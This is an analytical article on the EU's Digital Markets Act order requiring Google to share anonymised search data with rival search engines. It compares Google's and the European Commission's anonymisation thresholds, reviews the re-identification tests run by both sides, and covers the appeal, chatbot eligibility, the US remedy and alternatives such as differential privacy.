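Companies improve their search engines using data on what people do with the results. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines describes typing "grand prix", leaving the results within two seconds, then typing "grand prix attack" and clicking on a chess site. Google can learn from this that "grand prix" sometimes means a chess opening, but a small search engine may never have a user who makes these searches.

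Google's search data is useful to rivals for unusual queries, since any search engine can already handle common ones such as "capital of Switzerland". According to a Google figure in PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new. Rivals also want to know which pages people visit, because crawling the whole web is expensive and many large sites admit only a few crawlers, nearly always including Google's.

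Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the DMA has required Google to give other search engines data on queries, the results people saw, their ranking and the clicks on them. Google must offer this data on fair terms and anonymise its users' personal data before sharing it. According to the law's explanatory text, anonymisation should not substantially degrade the data's quality or usefulness.

### Google's threshold of 30 people

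Google began offering a dataset the day before the duty took effect. It had two thresholds, according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's full reasoning. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text in the previous 13 months. It gave figures for a result, such as its clicks, only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. If fewer had, Google counted users across all device types, and then across all countries, to try to reach five.

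The first threshold removed 30–40% of all searches but 90–100% of distinct queries. For example, if people made 1,000 searches, of which 650 were for "weather" and the other 350 were all different, a threshold of 30 would remove 35% of the searches but 99.7% of the distinct queries (350 of 351).

A lower threshold would not have helped rivals much. Of the different queries Google receives worldwide over 13 months, 80–90% each come from only one person, so even a threshold of two would remove most of them.

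The offer had other faults. The data was 4.5 months old on average, gave totals instead of individual searches, and cost up to €9.9 million for a full quarter. Google also refused to supply the data to chatbots. By 2026 it had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample. Desfontaines, whom the Commission hired to help design a replacement, considers the anonymisation the biggest problem. He used to lead Google's anonymisation consulting team, so he knows the subject well, but he is hardly neutral in this dispute.

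### The Commission's threshold for each word

The European Commission requires Google to process individual searches instead of totals. The main steps are:

1. Google removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could link one search to another. The date stays.
2. Software picks out names, street addresses, phone numbers and similar items, and splits the rest of the query into words. If any item or word has not appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in European users over 13 months, Google deletes the whole search.
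3. Google deletes queries longer than 95% of those in the same language. In English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day from the same region, on the same type of device and in the same language. If there are fewer, Google gives only the country, and if there are still fewer than 1,000, it deletes the search.

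According to the Commission, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

Google then restores a little context by linking up to three searches by the same person if each one refines the last, for instance by adding words to it. A rival could see that somebody went from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack", but not what else they searched for that evening.

Raising the second step's threshold from 50 people to 100 would remove less than an additional 10 percentage points of distinct queries. Counting words instead of whole queries therefore matters far more than the exact threshold.

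Contracts provide the rest of the protection. A recipient must keep the data in a separate system and delete it after 13 months, and may not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks the recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year. The data arrives in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Google may charge the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, with a higher margin in exceptional cases.

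### Three searches under both methods

| Search | Google's method | The Commission's method |
|---|---|---|
| best climbing gym Vienna 2026 | Removed, unless 30 people typed exactly this | Kept, because every word is common |
| john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department | Removed | Removed, because hardly anyone searches for the phone number |
| pregnant by my boss at graz fire station | Removed | Kept, because every word is common |

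The first search comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal analysis of the April draft. The search is rare only because people phrase things differently, and it reveals nothing about who typed it. Under the Commission's method, a rival would also see which gyms Google listed and which one the person chose. If the rival's own crawler had missed that gym's website, the rival would know to add it.

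The second search is the Commission's example of how the software splits a query. The address might well pass the threshold because it is the Commission's headquarters, but the whole search is deleted if even one item in it is rare.

The third search is the hard case because each word is harmless on its own, but together they might let somebody who works at the fire station guess who wrote it. Google's method catches this search, but the Commission's doesn't. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, which compares the April draft with the July decision, confirms that a unique combination of common words still gets through.

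The Commission relies on other protections here. The employee who reads the search at a rival company probably knows nobody at the fire station, may not look for the author, and can't see the author's other searches. But these protections would help the author little if the data leaked.

### Whose data Google has to protect

Google and the Commission also disagree about whose data the law requires Google to anonymise. The Commission believes Google has to anonymise only the person who searched. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide who searched but can leave Mbappé's name in. The dataset therefore still contains personal data about other people, and recipients have to handle that data under the GDPR. Google tried to remove everybody's personal data, which partly explains why it deleted so much.

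The International Center for Law & Economics' *The European Commission's Search-Data Trust Fall* criticises the Commission for forcing Google to share queries while insisting that they are no longer personal data at all. This overstates the Commission's position, at least in the final decision, where the Commission accepts that the queries contain other people's data.

The second disagreement is over whether contracts can count towards anonymisation. Google argues that identification must be practically impossible before the data leaves its servers, and that a recipient's promise can't make identifiable data anonymous. The Commission follows draft guidelines it wrote with the EDPB on how the DMA and the GDPR apply together. Under the draft, a gatekeeper should choose the anonymisation method that keeps the data most useful, and contracts and internal controls can address the remaining risk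 of identification.

The Banco Popular ruling partly supports the Commission, because it made whether coded data counts as personal depend on what the recipient can realistically find out. A company that faces yearly audits and keeps the data in a separate system has fewer realistic ways to identify anyone. However, the second Wolters Kluwer analysis argues that the DMA cannot set a lower standard than the GDPR, and that the July decision may not meet the GDPR standard.

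Google also argues that the rival search engines receiving its data could match it against their own logs, since many of their users also use Google. If someone types the same unusual question into Google and a rival's chatbot on the same day, the rival could find the question in Google's data and guess that it came from its own customer. Google doubts that anyone could reliably detect such matching.

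The rival would learn fairly little, though. It already knew about the question, and would learn only the results that Google showed, what the person clicked and perhaps one or two closely related searches. The danger would be much greater if one match revealed a person's whole search history. This happened in 2006, when the internet company AOL published search logs with a number in place of each user's name, and journalists identified people by reading all the searches under one number.

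### Google's attack on the April draft

In spring 2026 Google said its engineers had taken less than two hours to identify users from data processed under the Commission's draft anonymisation method. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* attributed the claim to one of the company's leading privacy researchers. Google told Politico that it had linked some of these users to sensitive details such as a pregnancy.

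Google's two-hour claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. Google had not published its method when the first Wolters Kluwer analysis appeared. The Commission, which saw more of the work, says that a team of 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts spent at least two months testing one week of Irish searches, using a great deal of computing power, and the two hours cover only part of that exercise. The engineers also worked without the access controls and monitoring that recipients will have to use.

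The Commission had set three tests for whether the technical steps leave too much risk. They fail if an attacker has a significant chance of doing any of the following:

- choosing a particular person and finding some of their searches
- choosing a search at random and identifying who made it
- identifying a large number of people by fairly simple methods.

It concluded that Google had done none of these, because its engineers had looked for the worst examples. Google also found about 2,400 searches in a week of European data that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission called this extremely rare, which is true as a share of all searches, but at that rate there would be about 125,000 a year. Google counted them before applying the threshold of 50 people, which would remove many, and some of the addresses may have been doctors' offices rather than homes.

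Like Google, the rival search engine Brave was critical. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, a Brave representative said that the data was not "provably anonymous" and that Google should not share it in that form. Brave could benefit from the data as a rival, but it also sells search results to other companies, some of which would need them less if they had Google's data.

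### What the Commission changed and tested

The Commission made the method considerably stricter between April and July:

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Users who must share the same location, device type and language | 50 | 1,000 |
| Smallest area for a location | Map cells of at least 3 square kilometres | Regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Searches by one person that Google may link | No fixed limit | Three |
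| Recipient's computer system | Ban on copies to staff devices | Separate system that cannot combine the data with anything else |

Desfontaines accepts that some of Google's findings led to these changes, so its attack did improve users' privacy.

Two outside experts also tested the method for the Commission. They tried to work out which searches came from the same person, since linking them would recreate the AOL problem. In one experiment, a language model sorted searches into 30,000 sets, each meant to contain one person's searches, and the experts read the five most sensitive sets. Many sets mixed different people's searches, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody. In another experiment, the chance of correctly linking searches on similar topics was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000 searches. Linking unrelated searches was close to guesswork.

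Google found an error in the experts' report. The success rate for linking very similar searches in groups of 5,000 was about 50%, not 20%. Such links tell an attacker little, because they connect searches like "knee pain" and "knee pain running". The experts could rarely make more harmful links, such as one between "knee pain" and somebody's employer.

Five sets is a small sample, and Google complained that the tests concentrated on English and on searches from a single day. *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research institute, supported the Commission's general approach but said the Commission had not explained its thresholds. It called for neutral experts to keep testing the method, because Google gains if tests show a high risk and its rivals gain if they show a low one.

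In June, Google asked for 60 days to develop a better method and 30 days for independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gave it only six months to decide. Three more months might have produced better evidence, but Google had contributed to the shortage of time. The Commission's experts asked for test data on 11 February and could not use it properly until 8 April.

In May Google had also offered an alternative that replaced each rare query with the most similar common one. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", so a rival would no longer know that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that less than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

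### Lobbying during the consultation

The Commission's decision also records how Google tried to influence the public consultation on the draft. The company contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics, think tanks and trade associations. It sent at least 15 of them a one-page graphic with a link to the consultation and a warning that Google would have to release data "in the wild". The graphic didn't mention that only audited companies under contract would get the data.

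At least 30 of those contacted made submissions or wrote to the Commission, and most of them agreed with Google. At least 18 respondents had a recent connection with the company, such as funding or employment. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits. That seems like the right approach, because a paid expert can still find a real flaw. But the number of critics is weak evidence that the draft was unsafe.

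### The appeal

Google challenged the search and Android decisions in the EU's General Court in late September 2026. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the search decision, citing a risk of serious harm to users' privacy. The court had not announced a ruling on that request by early December. Unless the court suspends the decision, Google must start sharing data in January 2027.

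Google has a reasonable argument for a suspension, because nobody can take back people's searches once they have leaked. But a case can last years, and meanwhile Google's rivals would have only the old dataset, which almost nobody bought.

*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's objection to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The phrase "search history" is misleading because recipients get separate searches, with at most three linked together. Google's other objection, that users have not consented, depends on the dispute about anonymisation, because Google doesn't need consent to share data that really is anonymous.

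### What chatbots may do with the data

ChatGPT and its competitors can apply for Google's search data. Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines, but the Commission disagreed because a chatbot that looks things up on the web has to find and rank pages much as a search engine does. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is a newer company, have raised more than €50 million.

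A chatbot company may use the data to find better web pages for its answers, but not to train a general-purpose model. If it trains another kind of model on the data, such as one that ranks pages, it has to test that the model doesn't reproduce searches that could identify someone. The data will therefore not replace the chats that OpenAI and Anthropic collect and use to improve the answers themselves.

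The Commission considers Google's chatbot, Gemini, a way of using Google Search, but has postponed deciding how Google should share data from it. If people move their searches from Google's website to Gemini, rivals will receive a shrinking share of the search data Google collects.

The order may also help competition less than its detail suggests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks data alone is unlikely to make the market competitive, partly because Google pays to be the default search engine on other companies' products. According to the second Wolters Kluwer analysis, Google has good reason to be slow, since it will earn little from sharing and could lose customers. Good but poorly funded newcomers may not qualify for the data.

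### The American remedy

An American judge, Amit Mehta, also ordered Google to share search data, in September 2025, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The two orders differ in several ways:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data about users | Queries, results seen, rankings and clicks | Data on how users interact with search |
| Google's index of web pages | Not included | Partly included |
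| Advertising data | Position of adverts and users' behaviour around them, but not the adverts' web addresses | Not included |
| Duration | Up to five years for each recipient | Six years |
| Price | Added cost plus a limited return | Marginal cost |
| Privacy safeguards | Detailed thresholds in the decision | Largely left for later, with advice from a technical committee |
| Status in December 2026 | Under appeal | Under appeal |

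The American approach to privacy is more flexible, because experts can adjust the safeguards without a new ruling. But rivals can't tell in advance how much data the safeguards will remove. If they included Google's threshold of 30 people, the user data would have the same fault as the company's first European dataset.

Index data poses much less risk to users, because a list of web pages doesn't record who visited them. It would help rivals decide what to crawl, which is one of the main reasons they want rare searches in Europe. But it would not show them which page satisfied the person who typed "grand prix attack".

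### Whether differential privacy could have worked

Differential privacy would have given users a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which the Commission's method does not provide. Desfontaines says his team ruled out differential privacy because it would have left too little useful data, and a simple calculation supports this claim.

Suppose each person contributes one query. Google counts how many people typed each query, adds random noise of about 1/ε to the count, and releases the query only if the result exceeds a threshold T. The guarantee allows a query that only one person typed to get through with a probability of at most δ. With a standard kind of noise, this requires

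T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and a δ of one in ten billion, the values discussed earlier for keyboards, T is about 23, so differential privacy would remove nearly as many rare queries as Google's threshold of 30. Most people make hundreds of searches a year. Protecting all of one person's searches together needs much more noise, which would raise T into the hundreds or higher.

A better algorithm can't avoid this, because most of the different queries were each typed by only one person. Google could still use it to publish statistics about common searches or to train a model that corrects spelling, but a rival wouldn't learn about the climbing gym's website from either.

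### Whether rivals could have trained on Google's servers

Another option would have been to keep the logs on Google's computers and let rivals send ranking models to be trained there, much as federated learning sends a keyboard model to phones. Google would return each trained model with enough noise to protect individuals. The model could learn from whole search sessions, which the shared dataset leaves out, and no employee of the rival would read anyone's searches.

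The Commission considered a simpler version, in which recipients could use the data only in an environment hosted by Google. It rejected this partly because, when its own experts tried to test the anonymisation in such an environment, Google told them that it had reached the maximum number of accounts. A rival would have been less able than a regulator to complain, and might also have had to show its models to Google.

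An independent operator could solve much of this problem with trusted execution environments. These sealed processors would hide the rival's model from Google and the searches from the rival, and would release only results that met a privacy standard.

Private training would work best for ranking, where the rival wants a trained model. It would work badly for crawling, where the rival wants the addresses of rarely visited pages, because a strict privacy standard would remove those addresses from the output. The rival's engineers also couldn't read examples to see why their search engine had failed. Private training could supplement the shared data by covering the longer sessions, but on its own it would still leave rivals without many of the rare pages they need.
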